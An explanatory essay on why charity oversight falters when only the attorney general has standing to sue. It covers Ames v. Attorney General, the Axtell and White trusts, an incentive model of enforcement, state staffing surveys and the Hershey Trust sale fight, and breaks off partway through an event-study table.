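# Why oversight fails when the only party with standing lacks motive to act

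## Standing to enforce a charity's purpose

In the United States and England, the attorney general, a government's chief law officer, is mainly responsible for holding charities to their purposes. Members of the public who believe a charity is misusing its money can complain to the attorney general but usually cannot sue the charity. The right to bring a particular complaint to court is called *standing*, and it is *exclusive* when only one party has it. Charity law is the standard example of a wider problem in oversight, in which only one party can enforce a duty and that party may gain nothing by doing so. The problem has recently arisen in artificial intelligence because OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a charity.

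To have standing in a US federal court, a plaintiff must show that they have suffered an injury or are likely to suffer one. A sincere wish to see the law obeyed is not enough. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine's challenge to the federal rules on the abortion drug mifepristone solely for lack of standing, as the law firm Nixon Peabody explained in *Supreme Court decision on mifepristone does not address FDA's regulatory approval authority* (2024). In most fields this requirement does little harm to enforcement, because a breach hurts somebody who then has a reason to sue, but a breach of a charity's purpose often hurts nobody in particular.

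### One named beneficiary and six thousand unnamed ones

In a trust, one person, the *settlor*, gives property to another, the *trustee*, to manage for someone else's benefit. The trustee owes *fiduciary duties*, chiefly a duty of loyalty (to serve the trust's ends rather than the trustee's own) and a duty of care. In a family trust, the settlor names the beneficiaries. If the trustee steals from the fund, they lose money and can sue to recover it. A *charitable trust* has a public purpose, such as education or the relief of poverty, instead of named beneficiaries.

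Mary Katherine Axtell, who died in 1960, left gifts to both named people and charity in her will. Seven people were to receive the income of a Missouri farm for as long as any of them lived. A different farm was to become a stock ranch and later a boarding ranch, where children aged five to twelve would learn about farm life, and surplus money was to help capable children from two counties through higher education. Parents and children eventually sued the trustee, a local trust company, alleging that it had never run the ranch or helped anyone with their studies. They claimed to represent at least 6,000 people. In *State Ex Rel. Nixon v. Hutcherson* (2003), the Supreme Court of Missouri barred the trial court from hearing the group's claims. Because the trustee chose who received help, none of the 6,000 could show that they were certain to receive any, and a person who only might benefit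 has no more standing than the rest of the public. The ruling did not affect the separate claims of another plaintiff, the last survivor of the seven named people.

Missouri's attorney general joined the trust company in asking for the dismissal of that case. He contested the parents' right to sue but did not defend the way the company had run the trust, and he remained free to sue it himself. But the group's allegations about the ranch went untested in that suit.

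Many modern charities take another legal form, the *nonprofit corporation*. It owns its property itself and directors run it, but it has no shareholders to collect the profits. (One Californian version is called a "nonprofit public benefit corporation", according to the California Attorney General's Office (2024) guide for charities, whereas a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company.) Directors owe fiduciary duties much as trustees do. The details differ between the two forms and from state to state, but the attorney general's authority covers charities of every form, according to The ALI Adviser's *Role of State Attorneys General*, an extract from a draft restatement of charity law by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars.

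### From the Crown to the attorney general

English courts would not normally recognise a trust unless somebody could hold the trustee to it. Charitable trusts had no such person, so the courts gave that role to the king. Under the doctrine of *parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country", the Crown protected those who could not protect themselves. MacRae, in *The Attorney General's Role in Relation to Charities*, follows the leading English textbook in tracing this to the feudal order after the Norman conquest, when the Crown watched over wards and, by extension, charities. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, explained in 1818, in *The Attorney-General, at The Relation of W Izard v Brown*, that the king had a duty to protect charitable property and his law officer carried it out. Hansard (1999) records a British minister describing the role to Parliament in nearly the same terms.

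The king's role in overseeing charities survived American independence. The usual account of who took it over appears in *Mormon Church v. United States*, an 1890 U.S. Supreme Court decision about the property of a church that Congress had dissolved. According to the decision, the Crown's powers over charities passed to the people of the states, and the legislature now stood in the king's place. The judges thought the power as necessary in a republic as in a monarchy, because a charity's beneficiaries, like infants, are often unable to defend their own rights. In practice the work went to the attorneys general. *Whose Public?* (Brody, 2004), a study of how states police charities, found that essentially every state's attorney general has inherited the role.

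The attorney general's role is narrower than the royal language suggests. The office does not own the charity's assets. It can investigate and demand documents, but it must persuade a judge to order trustees to act.

### Ames v. Attorney General

The leading case on whether anyone can make an attorney general reconsider a decision not to go to court is the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Ames v. Attorney General* (1955). The dispute was over the Arnold Arboretum, a collection of living trees and shrubs in Boston that Harvard University had held in trust since 1872. By the 1950s the arboretum had an endowment of about $5 million, a library of about 40,000 books and a herbarium, or reference collection of dried plants, with nearly 700,000 specimens. Harvard planned to move most of the books and specimens to Cambridge and combine them with its other botanical collections. A group of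 the arboretum's supporters believed this would be a breach of trust, arguing that donors had given the money for the arboretum, not for botany at Harvard in general.

The arboretum's supporters had given it money, and all but two sat on the committee that Harvard's overseers had appointed to visit it, but none of that gave them standing. Harvard, the only trustee, declined to ask a court whether its plan was lawful. The supporters therefore asked the attorney general to let them sue as *relators*, private people who bring a suit in the government's name. In July 1953 an assistant attorney general refused on his behalf. The assistant wrote that Harvard had acted honestly and within the bounds of reasonable judgement, so there was no breach, and that lending the attorney general's name to everyone who disagreed with a trustee in good faith would invite vexatious lawsuits.

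The supporters then sued the attorney general. Above all, they wanted a court to test the question, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Arboretum Dry Leaves and Discontent* (1954). They asked the judges to order him to reconsider, rather than to order a suit against Harvard. He was to consider only whether the dispute deserved a court's attention, whatever he thought of Harvard's chances.

The judges in *Ames* held that the attorney general's decision not to sue was "purely executive" and that no court could review it, any more than it could review a prosecutor's decision to drop a charge. They were "appalled" at the prospect of self-appointed members of the public questioning an official about the arguments he had listened to and the view of the law he had taken. By statute the attorney general "shall enforce" the proper use of charitable funds, but after *Ames* he can meet that obligation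 by reading the papers and declining to sue. The judges did distinguish cases in which an official had altogether refused to perform a public duty, but the supporters conceded that this attorney general had heard them out.

English law gives the attorney general at least as much weight. In 2020 a High Court judge held that if the attorney general decides that property is not held for charity, that view is "in effect, binding" on those who claim that it is, according to *Disputes over charitable trusts, and the role of the Attorney-General* (2020), by the barristers' chambers XXIV.

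The arboretum's supporters were eventually able to sue because Massachusetts got a new attorney general, Edward McCormack. In December 1958 he agreed to let members of their association bring the case, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Corporation Faces Trial in Breach of* (1958). By then Harvard had moved the collections. The court's fact-finder found that the arboretum's separate reputation had markedly declined, and that Harvard had refused to declare that it was acting solely in the arboretum's interests because it knew it was not. Harvard still won in *Attorney Gen. v. President & Fellows of Harvard College* (1966), where the majority of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that the 1872 deed left the university free to consider the good of botany at Harvard as a whole, provided that it used the assets for the arboretum's purposes.

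This result gives some support to the official who refused in 1953. He had read the law as the court eventually did, and the lawsuit he tried to prevent took years and left the books where they were. Yet the vote was three to two, according to the Arnold Arboretum's *Annual Report 1965-1966* (1966), so the question was plainly fit for a court, and the majority itself thought Harvard would have been wise to seek a ruling at the outset. Whether the question could reach a court depended on who held that official's office.

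### The case for a single enforcer

Courts have defended exclusive standing for well over a century, and their reasons are better than they may seem to the losing side in *Ames*. A charity's beneficiaries disagree. Some parents in Axtell's two counties might have wanted the ranch, while others might have preferred to sell it and use the money for college. The treatise that the Supreme Court of Missouri relied on calls such people a "large and shifting class", none of whom can prove that they will benefit, and concludes that one authority should decide for all of them whether to sue.

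Lawsuits also cost the charity money, because trustees usually pay for their defence out of the trust. Even a hopeless claim therefore uses up funds meant for the charity's purpose. A well-known institution has many potential opponents among its neighbours, former students and disappointed applicants, and the judges in *Ames* feared that charities would face "attack from all sides".

A single enforcer can also end a dispute for good. If any citizen could reopen a settlement between a charity and the attorney general, trustees would have little reason to settle. MacRae, writing about Jersey, where the law on this point follows England's, notes that when the attorney general agrees to change a trust on behalf of charity in general, only that official or a successor could challenge the change. In one English case he discusses, an attorney general's settlement bound two named charities that would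 have received more if the case had continued. The charities knew of the settlement and did not object. A refusal to sue is much less final than a settlement, as Harvard learned in 1958.

Limits on standing also protect the trustees' freedom to decide. Trustees have to choose between defensible uses of limited money, and many complaints about breach of trust are really complaints about those choices. Even the attorney general may not substitute a different judgement for the trustees' on matters within their discretion, according to The ALI Adviser. If anyone could sue, people who had lost an argument inside a charity could try to win it in court, and cautious people would hesitate to join a board.

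Two of the arguments for leaving enforcement to a public official are in tension. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court's 1957 decision in *Pruner Estate* justified public enforcement on the ground that private parties have too little financial interest in charitable trusts to oversee them. The Massachusetts judges worried that too many private parties would sue. If the Pennsylvania reasoning held everywhere, few would, and courts would hardly need to keep them out. Each court was probably right about some charities. A famous arboretum with well-connected friends draws litigants, while an obscure trust may draw none. The Pennsylvania argument shows why a public official must be able to sue, and the Massachusetts one shows why others perhaps should not, but neither gives the official a reason to sue.

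### Trustees and directors

The attorney general is seldom the only party with standing. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of trust law, as quoted in teaching notes from the Pennsylvania bar association DCBA, a co-trustee, a successor trustee, the settlor, or someone with a special interest in the trust can also sue. Massachusetts gives the settlor this right in *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 405*, though it is of little use once the settlor is dead. The directors of a nonprofit corporation can generally have the corporation sue a fellow director.

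Trustees and directors are often the first to know of a breach, but they seldom sue over one. Suing puts them in conflict with their colleagues, and any money they recover goes to the charity. A trustee who attended the meetings where things went wrong may also be liable for the result. Brody found that board members under investigation prefer to reform quietly, without embarrassment or personal liability. Her example is the New York Stock Exchange, which was then a nonprofit but not a charity. In January 2004 its board asked New York's attorney general to look into the $187 million pay package that a previous board had granted to the chief executive. The board wrote that the attorney general was "more capable of pursuing the matter than the Exchange itself". Brody suspected that the exchange was reluctant to sue its own former directors.

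Sometimes a trust's own trustees are the defendants. George Robert White, who died in 1922, left a fund to the City of Boston for "works of public utility and beauty". Its trustees are the mayor, the president of the city council, the city auditor and the heads of two local associations. In December 2024 the city signed agreements under which a professional women's soccer club would share a rebuilt stadium on the fund's land. A parks charity and twenty residents sued the city, the trustees and the club, arguing among other things that this put trust property to private use. The attorney general had decided not to sue and filed a brief supporting the city. The plaintiffs asked for a looser standing rule for cases where the public enforcer has declined to act.

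The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2026) ruled in August of that year that the plaintiffs could not sue to enforce White's will. The judges reasoned that an attorney general who concludes that a suit is unwarranted is exercising her authority, and that letting others sue at that point would bring on the barrage of claims the rule exists to prevent. They rejected a separate claim about parkland after a full hearing, but dismissed the claims under the will without deciding whether the agreements had breached it. The agreements may be proper, but the people who had a reason to challenge them had no right to do so. That right belonged to the trustees accused of the breach and an attorney general who sided with the city, and neither had a reason to use it.

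## When an enforcer acts and when it does not

The dispute over White's fund is one instance of a general argument that exclusive standing leads to too little enforcement. The argument has four premises:

1. Only one party, the *enforcer*, can sue over a breach.
2. The enforcer sues only if it expects to gain more from the suit than the suit will cost it.
3. The enforcer keeps little or nothing of what the suit wins for the public.
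4. Nobody else can fill the gap when the enforcer does nothing.

If all four hold, some breaches will continue even though stopping them would be worth far more than it costs. This can happen even when the official is diligent and honest, because one group pays for the suit and another gets the benefits.

For charities, the attorney general is almost the only party with standing to sue. NAAG (2021), the attorneys general's association, lists cases that "only the attorney general" can pursue, including the theft of money that donors gave for cancer research. *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), written by state and federal charity officials, gives a similar list but uses the phrase "often only", which rightly allows for suits by co-trustees and directors.

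### The public's calculation and the enforcer's

Suppose a suit has a probability *p* of succeeding, would restore an amount *B* to a charity if it did, and would cost everyone involved a total of *C*. The enforcer bears part of that cost, *c*, and keeps a share *s* of any recovery. It may also gain or lose in other ways, through votes, reputation or the satisfaction of doing its duty. *V* is the net value, in money terms, that it expects from these other gains and losses.

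| The public gains from a suit if | The enforcer brings the suit if |
|---|---|
| *p* × *B* > *C* | *p* × *s* × *B* + *V* > *c* |

The enforcer's *motive* is the left side of its inequality minus the right. For an attorney general, *s* is usually zero, because the money goes back to the charity. (For a shareholder who sues on a company's behalf, *s* is slightly above zero, since the shares may rise.) When *s* is zero, the enforcer's test is *V* > *c*, which doesn't include the size of the loss. A $40 million breach gives the office no more reason to sue than a $400,000 one, unless the larger sum also brings more votes, more press coverage or a stronger sense of duty.

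Suppose trustees have misused $40 million, and a suit costing $2 million has a 50% chance of recovering all of it. The expected recovery is $20 million, so the public's expected net gain is $18 million. If the trustees spend another $2 million of the trust's money on their defence, the expected gain is still $16 million. Ignoring those defence costs, the suit would be worth bringing at any chance of success above 5%.

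For the attorney general's charity section, the same case would use up the year's entire $2 million budget, and the section would keep none of the recovery. It therefore has reason to sue only if *V* exceeds the value to the office of everything else the section would have done that year. If the office could keep a tenth of whatever it recovered, its expected share would be $2 million and it would break even. This is the basic idea behind economic theories of paid private enforcement.

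Whether the section should sue the trustees also depends on what else it could do with the money. If the year's budget would otherwise pay for twenty small cases with a total expected net gain of $5 million, the section should drop them and sue the trustees. If the small cases are worth $25 million, the section should leave the trustees alone, and the public loses the $18 million because the budget is too small for both. The legislature sets that budget. An extra $2 million would bring an expected $20 million to the charity and nothing to the treasury, whereas the same money spent on collecting taxes would bring in revenue. Brody thought legislatures' budget and staffing decisions showed ambivalence about letting attorneys general oversee charities at all. A charity section that wants to sue may lack the money because the legislature has no motive to provide it.

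### Votes and the Texas criteria

Most US states elect their attorney general, and an elected official can benefit politically from a case while keeping none of the recovery. This is a good objection to any version of the argument that treats money as the only reward. Charity officials may also care about the work for its own sake. Both motives belong in *V*, and how much they help depends on whether *V* is large in the cases where the public has the most at stake.

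Some evidence comes from the Texas Attorney General's *A Guide to Charitable Trust Case Review* (2010), which lists criteria for choosing which charity cases to investigate. Several follow the public's inequality. Staff are to consider how much money is involved, how likely the office is to win, and whether a court order would do any good. Others concern the office itself. Staff should ask how much of their time the case would take, which other cases they would have to give up, and whether the defendant is "unusually litigious and likely to drain our resources". They should also ask whether the public cares about the issue, whether there is public pressure to act, and whether the case would be professionally rewarding for staff. The guide does not weight the criteria.

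Under one criterion, staff should prefer cases in which the victims have the least access to other remedies, and should check whether other charities have both "an incentive and standing" to sue. This counts against the argument, because an office that took the criterion seriously would give priority to breaches that nobody else can pursue.

The $40 million case does well on that criterion and on the amount at stake, but badly on staff time and on the cases forgone. The trustees are likely to fight hard because they can pay their lawyers out of the trust. If the settlor is long dead and the trust never asks the public for money, the case also fits poorly with the guide's first principle, which is to choose the cases with the largest economic loss to "prospective donors". Fake charities that telephone pensioners would fit better. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*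 (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) reports on interviews with 39 state charity offices, conducted for a survey by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School. Of these offices, 62% named fundraising abuses as a common area of enforcement and 36% named the enforcement of trusts. The gap may reflect how often each kind of abuse occurs. One would also expect elected officials to favour fundraising cases, because a cheated donor can vote and complain, unlike a child who never hears of a scholarship.

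Political rewards can also push an attorney general to act when the public has little to gain. Pennsylvania's attorney general was running for governor when he went to court in 2002 to stop the sale of the Hershey chocolate company. Brody observed that charities' wealth attracts most attention when governments are short of money. Her example is Connecticut's attorney general, who accused Yale New Haven Hospital of paying out too little from funds donated for the care of poor patients. Some of those patients would otherwise have relied on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, which was straining the state's budget. The state would therefore save money if the suit succeeded, so *s* in the inequality was above zero.

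*Allocating State Authority Over Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* (2023), an essay by a Notre Dame law professor, defends leaving these decisions to a politician. It argues that critics overlook the advantages of a political enforcer and the restraint that courts and tight budgets already impose. Courts can stop an attorney general who goes too far, but after *Ames* they can do almost nothing about one who fails to act.

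### Motive, capacity, information and capture

An office that does not sue may lack something other than motive. It lacks *capacity* if it wants to sue but does not have the staff, money, expertise or legal powers. It lacks *information* if it does not know about the breach, or knows too little to judge the size of the loss and the chance of winning. A *captured* office has come to serve the people it oversees, or their allies, and gains by leaving them alone. In the inequality, *V* is near zero for an office that is merely unmotivated and below zero for one that is captured.

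All four produce the same inaction, so an observer has to tell them apart by watching what happens when something changes. If the legislature doubles the charity section's budget and large cases follow, the office had lacked capacity. If it spends the new money on press releases and small fundraising cases, money was not the main obstacle. If a newspaper publishes the trust's accounts and the office sues within weeks, it had probably lacked information, although the publicity will also have raised *V*. A confidential tip from an insider is a better test, because it gives the office the facts without publicity. If the office has those facts and enough money but does not act until the story reaches the front page, it lacked motive.

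Publicity also helps distinguish an indifferent office from a captured one. An indifferent office will act once action becomes popular, while a captured one will resist, or pursue the same breach at other charities and spare its friends. There is little direct evidence of capture in charity enforcement, but Brody describes conditions that could lead to capture. In the disputes she studied, state officials tried to put local business and political leaders, sometimes including political contributors, on charities' boards. An attorney general may then have to decide whether to investigate allies.

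A more innocent possibility is that the enforcer has looked at the case and sees no breach, as with the refusal in the Arnold Arboretum dispute. The supporters had made their case and offered to bring the suit themselves, so neither ignorance nor a shortage of staff explains the refusal. The record does not show whether the official would have decided differently if the office had had something to gain.

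### How many people do the work

The law professor Kenneth Karst argued as early as 1960 that charity enforcement lacked resources. In *The Efficiency of the Charitable Dollar*, published in the Harvard Law Review, he called for a separate state body to supervise charities. Such a body would not have to weigh a charity case against a murder appeal or a consumer fraud case, but it would still keep nothing it recovered.

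The most detailed figures on capacity come from Lott and colleagues, who surveyed the state offices that oversee charities in 2013 and 2014. These include secretaries of state and consumer agencies as well as attorneys general, and 92% of the 61 offices responded. Across 48 states and territories, they counted about 355 people, including accountants, investigators and support staff. Of these jurisdictions, 31% had less than one full-time post for overseeing charities, more than half had fewer than three, and only 19% had ten or more. They put the number of charities at about a million, which works out at roughly 2,800 per staff member.

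Small offices also have less information about charities, since they have fewer staff to read the filings. Every office with more than ten staff kept a database of charities, but only about one in seven offices with less than one full-time post did. Across all offices, fewer than half required charities to notify the attorney general of a merger or a voluntary dissolution, and only 14% required notice when a charity amended its articles of incorporation, the founding document that sets out its purpose. About 44% of states required any charities to file audited accounts.

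The numbers are more than a decade old, but there is little sign of improvement. Atkins and colleagues wrote in 2025 that state resources for oversight "largely remain static", while the tax authorities had approved more than 300,000 new charities from 2020 through 2023. Some states still have only one lawyer assigned to charities, working part-time.

It is harder to establish whether more staff would lead to more enforcement. Using the same survey, Adelstein and Boris found in *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?* that states with two oversight agencies reported a wider range of measures against charities that break registration rules, and also had more staff per charity. They warned that the data did not show the cause. Lott and colleagues found no statistical relationship between an office's size and most kinds of enforcement action, though larger offices were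 more likely to bring criminal cases and to seek restitution for the charity, which is the remedy the $40 million case calls for.

None of these comparisons measures how much enforcement takes place. The survey recorded only which kinds of action an office took, so an office that had won one injunction would have given the same answer as one that had won fifty. Lott and colleagues also asked about budgets but got no usable data. Their figures show that many states could not mount a $2 million suit even if the attorney general wanted to, but not how many would mount one if they had the money.

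### Letters and settlements

Counting lawsuits would miss most enforcement, which happens out of court. Of the offices that answered, 98% wrote to charities about violations, 88% reached settlement agreements and 85% resolved matters informally. Officials have good reason to keep this quiet, because they are supposed to protect the charity's assets as well as enforce the law, and a public accusation can frighten off donors. Cindy Lott told Nonprofit Quarterly that regulators would almost always rather help a charity improve than put it out of business, and that as a result "we don't know the true extent of enforcement". Atkins and colleagues add that states rarely publicise their warning letters, even where the law would let anyone see them.

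A letter costs the office very little, so it can satisfy the enforcer's inequality when a lawsuit cannot. If a $5,000 exchange of letters persuades a board to repay an improper loan, low *V* does no harm. Any account of under-enforcement that counts only court cases leaves out these successes.

But a settlement depends partly on what the trustees expect to happen if they refuse it. Suppose the trustees in the $40 million case believe the office is certain to sue. Their expected loss in court is $20 million, and they might settle for about that much. If they know the suit would use up the section's annual budget, and put the chance of its suing at one in ten, their expected loss is $2 million. They may agree to repay that, and the office can announce a settlement, but $38 million stays missing. A record full of settlements can therefore result from either effective or very weak enforcement,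 and only the terms would show which. Atkins and colleagues recommend informal methods chiefly for cases that affected few people, involved no fraudulent intent and ended with a promise to correct the fault.

### Who else might act

Other bodies can act on some of the breaches that an attorney general leaves alone. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, can withdraw a charity's tax exemption, but it examines fewer than 1% of exempt organisations each year. District attorneys and federal prosecutors bring most of the criminal cases. They can prosecute theft, but the parents in Axtell's two counties alleged that a trustee had neglected a trust's purpose, which is usually not a crime. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can sue sham charities and commercial fundraisers.

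Private people do try to enforce fiduciary duties themselves. Sugin, a scholar of nonprofit law, notes that courts dismiss many of these suits because the plaintiff lacks standing. Whatever the merits of their cases, those plaintiffs had enough motive to sue.

States have had more success by sharing the cost. In 2015 the FTC and 58 state agencies, from all fifty states and the District of Columbia, jointly sued the Cancer Fund of America and three related sham charities, which together had taken more than $187 million from donors. Atkins and colleagues explain that the amount a national campaign raises in any one state may be too small to prompt an investigation there, even when the total is enormous. The agencies divided up the accounting, witness interviews and drafting. Each paid a fraction of what a separate suit would have cost and shared the publicity, and small states took part in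 a case they might never have brought alone. In the inequality, cooperation lowered *c* and left *s* unchanged. The method suits fraud that crosses state lines, but attorneys general in the other forty-nine states have no reason to help with a local trust that has misused $40 million.

### Reputation and the effect of state law

Trustees may behave well even if nobody is likely to sue them. Most are volunteers who want to do some good, and in a scandal they can lose their standing in the community and the charity can lose income. *Constraining Managers without Owners* (Desai and Yetman, 2006) draws on research which found that donors respond strongly to any suggestion of wrongdoing, and that donations can take time to recover even after a charity has cleared its name.

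Reputation restrains a charity only if outsiders learn of misconduct and the charity needs their goodwill. Donors often cannot check how a charity spent their money, and many who have been cheated never learn of it. An endowed trust whose settlor is dead has no donors to lose. Reputation also depends on managers suffering personally when the organisation does badly. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2026), in *Control Without Ownership*, conclude that the link between an organisation's performance and its managers' personal fortunes is weaker in nonprofit hospitals than in companies with shareholders.

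The economists Desai and Yetman tried to measure what state law adds by counting each state's laws for overseeing nonprofits and comparing charities' behaviour across states. Their "detection" index covers eleven laws that give the authorities information, such as requirements for annual registration, audits, and notice to the attorney general of lawsuits and large asset sales. Tennessee had all eleven and Hawaii none. Their "prosecution" index covers six laws that make it easier to act on a breach, including one that lets people other than the attorney general sue.

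Desai and Yetman used the tax filings of 9,324 public charities from 1987 to 2000 and 10,242 private foundations from 1994 to 2000. Private foundations mostly give grants from one family's or donor's money. The sample excluded churches, schools and hospitals. Because theft rarely shows up in a tax filing, Desai and Yetman looked for signs that regulators treat as warnings, including high pay for insiders, low spending on charitable work, fundraising that cost at least as much as it brought in, and slow payouts by foundations.

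Charities in states with more detection laws did better on most of these measures. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the detection index was associated with just over half a percent more charitable spending and about 37% lower odds of loss-making fundraising. Foundations paid out about 8% more relative to their legal minimum. The prosecution index had no independent effect on public charities after controlling for detection laws. It was associated with lower pay for foundation officers, but that result depended on the statistical model.

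The prosecution finding is what one would expect if attorneys general seldom used their powers. The detection finding is harder to reconcile with the argument, because an enforcer without motive would ignore the extra filings. Donors and journalists may be using them, since several states put charities' accounts online. Another result points more directly to the attorney general. Managers can turn a charity's assets into salary by selling its property, and officers' pay tended to rise when a charity did so. The connection was weaker in states where the charity had to notify the attorney general of the sale. If this notice restrains managers, they must think the attorney general might act.

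These results need careful handling because strict states may differ from lenient ones in ways other than their laws. The study treated each state's laws as fixed, so it could not follow a state as its law changed. To account for other differences between states, Desai and Yetman predicted each state's laws from its population, the size of its economy and its vote for president. They got broadly similar results, but wealth and politics could also affect charities directly. The foundation results add to the doubt because many of the detection laws apply to organisations that solicit donations, and a foundation funded by one family has little need to solicit them.

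The contrast between detection and prosecution also depends on how Desai and Yetman sorted the laws. Their earlier draft (2005) had a separate group of four rules meant to keep a charity's assets out of insiders' hands, such as limits on converting to a for-profit company. These rules were among the most effective. In 2006 they moved three of the four into the prosecution index, which then showed little effect. In the published article (2015), they credit laws for "detecting and punishing" misbehaviour together. In both drafts, disclosure rules were associated with better behaviour, and general enforcement powers, such as standing for directors, made no measurable difference.

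### Whether there are many breaches to stop

An enforcer may bring few suits because there are few breaches. *Allocating State Authority Over Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* accepts that attorneys general provide little oversight, but notes that reformers have no data to support their assumption that a large amount of wrongdoing goes undiscovered. New enforcement would burden every charity, including the honest ones.

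The objection is fair about the numbers. The four premises imply that some worthwhile suits will not be brought, but not how many. If almost all trustees are honest, the loss may be small enough to tolerate. But the missing data are poor evidence of honesty, because the arrangement that discourages suits also hides breaches. Beneficiaries who cannot sue have little reason to investigate, and a state office with half a post cannot do much investigating for them.

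When somebody does check, the results can be worse than expected. In 2014 the IRS introduced a short form for organisations seeking tax exemption. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, a watchdog within the IRS, later studied organisations that had gained exemption with the form between 2015 and 2019. It found that between 26% and 46% of them did not qualify, according to Atkins and colleagues. These figures don't measure how many trustees misuse money, because failing to qualify for an exemption is very different from stealing from a trust. To estimate that, auditors would have to examine charities chosen at random instead of waiting for complaints from people who often do not know they have lost anything.

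## The Hershey Trust and the Bishop Estate

The disputes over two very rich charities, the Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania and the Bishop Estate in Hawaii, give a better view of attorneys general's motives than surveys of state offices do. Surveys can show what the offices have the staff to do, but not why an attorney general takes up a particular case. Both disputes went on for years and drew attention from judges, journalists and scholars, so readers can follow what the officials did at each stage and what they stood to gain or lose.

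### The school and its alumni

In 1909 the chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife, Catherine, created a trust for a boarding school for orphan boys in the Pennsylvania town he was building around his factory. Catherine died in 1915, and in 1918 Milton gave the trust most of his fortune, including control of the chocolate company. The school now takes poor boys and girls, whether or not their parents are alive, and charges them nothing. The trustee is the Hershey Trust Company, whose directors also manage the school. Because the trust owns the trust company, the directors in effect choose their own successors.

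Between 1970 and 2003 the Hershey trust's assets grew from $200 million to $5.5 billion. Judge Pellegrini of the Commonwealth Court, a Pennsylvania appeal court, recounted in 2005 that over the same period the number of children the trust served fell and the land set aside for housing them shrank from about 10,000 acres to 2,000. The trustees may spend only the trust's income, and by 1998 they had $608 million of it unspent.

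Attorneys general had not always protected this money for the school. In 1963 the attorney general and the trust company persuaded a court to release $50 million and 500 acres for a medical centre at Penn State University. According to Brody, the court gave no public notice and held no hearing. The money came from income the school had not managed to spend, but the state's university benefited, and nobody was there to object on behalf of future pupils.

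The school's graduates had formed an alumni association in 1930, at Milton Hershey's direction. From about 1990 its leaders complained that the trustees were drifting from the trust's purpose. They said the school was turning away children who needed a year-round home, that some trustees had conflicts of interest, and that land meant for children's homes was going to other Hershey businesses. They had some early success when the attorney general's office signed an agreement that kept a form of vocational training at the school. In 1999 the trustees asked a court to let them spend $25 million a year on an institute for training teachers of at-risk children. The attorney general's office first supported the plan and then opposed it. Judge Warren Morgan refused permission, holding that the trustees had to care for as many children as the income would allow.

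The office's main inquiry came about ten years after the complaints began. It lasted twelve months and ended in December 2001, when officials concluded that the trust company was departing from the trust's purpose and that conflicts of interest affected its decisions. They said that changing the trustees without changing the structure would not be enough, and they threatened to sue. The alumni had helped to pay for the investigation, and by Pellegrini's account they contributed millions of dollars to the whole process. In terms of the enforcement inequality, the office acted after the alumni had given it information and lowered its costs.

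The trustees disputed the criticism. Richard Thornburgh, a former governor they had hired to review their conduct, cleared them in 2000. *Hershey School Part of Fight Over Candy Giant* (Zehr, 2002) reports a school official's statement that the attorney general had not found the school in breach of its founding deed. However, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, in a later ruling against the alumni, recorded that the attorney general's office had found that the trust company was acting inconsistently with the trust's intent.

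The office and the trustees signed a reform agreement on 31 July 2002. Trustees would no longer sit on the boards of other Hershey businesses. The school would apply income limits to admissions so that places went to poor children, and would start a foster care programme. The agreement also restricted land transfers, revised the academic standards for admission and expulsion, and required the trustees to report to the office twice a year.

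### The sale that Fisher stopped

The attorney general's office had also worried about the trust's investments. More than half of its money was in one company, Hershey Foods, so a few bad years for chocolate could hurt the school. Under the law, trustees should normally diversify, because diversifying removes this kind of risk without lowering the expected return. In December 2001 an official suggested that the trustees do so. Brody reports that they took this to mean they might be liable if they did not consider selling their controlling stake. In May 2002 they turned down the company's offer to buy back their shares, which would have taken three to five years. On 25 July the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that they planned to sell the company.

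People in Hershey feared losing their jobs, and a local campaign called "Derail the Sale" began. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, was then the Republican candidate for governor. He announced his opposition to the sale at the same time as the reform agreement. His Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell, was against the sale too.

On 12 August Fisher asked the local Orphans' Court, which supervises trusts, to require the court's approval for any sale. He conceded in his petition that a sale would probably increase the trust's value, but objected that it might also lead to factory closures and damage the region's employment and tax base. In his view the public was the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so he had a duty to protect the public from any economic harm that a charity might do. The trustees replied that a charitable trust benefits the public by achieving its purpose, and that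 the only purpose named in the Hershey deed was the school.

Judge Morgan, who had refused the institute in 1999, granted a preliminary injunction on 4 September. It stopped the trustees from committing to a sale until he had ruled on Fisher's petition. Two weeks later the Commonwealth Court upheld the injunction by four to one. Colins (2002), writing for the majority in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, called the extent of the attorney general's authority an important question but did not answer it. The majority asked only whether Morgan had reasonable grounds for a temporary order. Pellegrini, the dissenter, thought that an attorney general could intervene only if the trustees were acting against the terms of the trust or if the terms themselves were against the public interest. He warned that otherwise the office could involve itself in the decisions of every charity in Pennsylvania.

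By the time the Commonwealth Court ruled, the trustees had voted ten to seven to reject every bid. The vote came late on 17 September, after ten hours of discussion. The highest bid was $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley, which had promised to keep the local factories open. The board's chairman had received death threats and was living with an armed guard.

Fisher's campaign ran advertisements crediting him with saving more than 6,000 jobs. Rendell's campaign answered that Fisher's office had told the board to sell. Fisher lost the election by almost ten points, and in 2003 he became a federal appeals judge.

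No one can be certain why Fisher acted. He said on television that his candidacy had nothing to do with the case, and that his office had never meant the trustees to sell the whole company. Rendell's position suggests that almost any politician seeking votes in Pennsylvania that summer would have opposed the sale. But that is also evidence of an electoral motive, because Fisher's office had pressed the trustees to diversify when few voters were paying attention and went to court to stop the sale when thousands objected.

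### What the trust lost

Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used Hershey's share price to estimate the cost of abandoning the sale. Their method, an *event study*, measures how much a piece of news changes a company's value. The researcher predicts the share's return on the day of the news from how it normally moves with the market, then subtracts this prediction from the actual return to get the *abnormal return*.

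| News | Previous close | Close after the news | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to sell becomes public, 25 July 2002 | $62.50 | $78.30 | over 25% |
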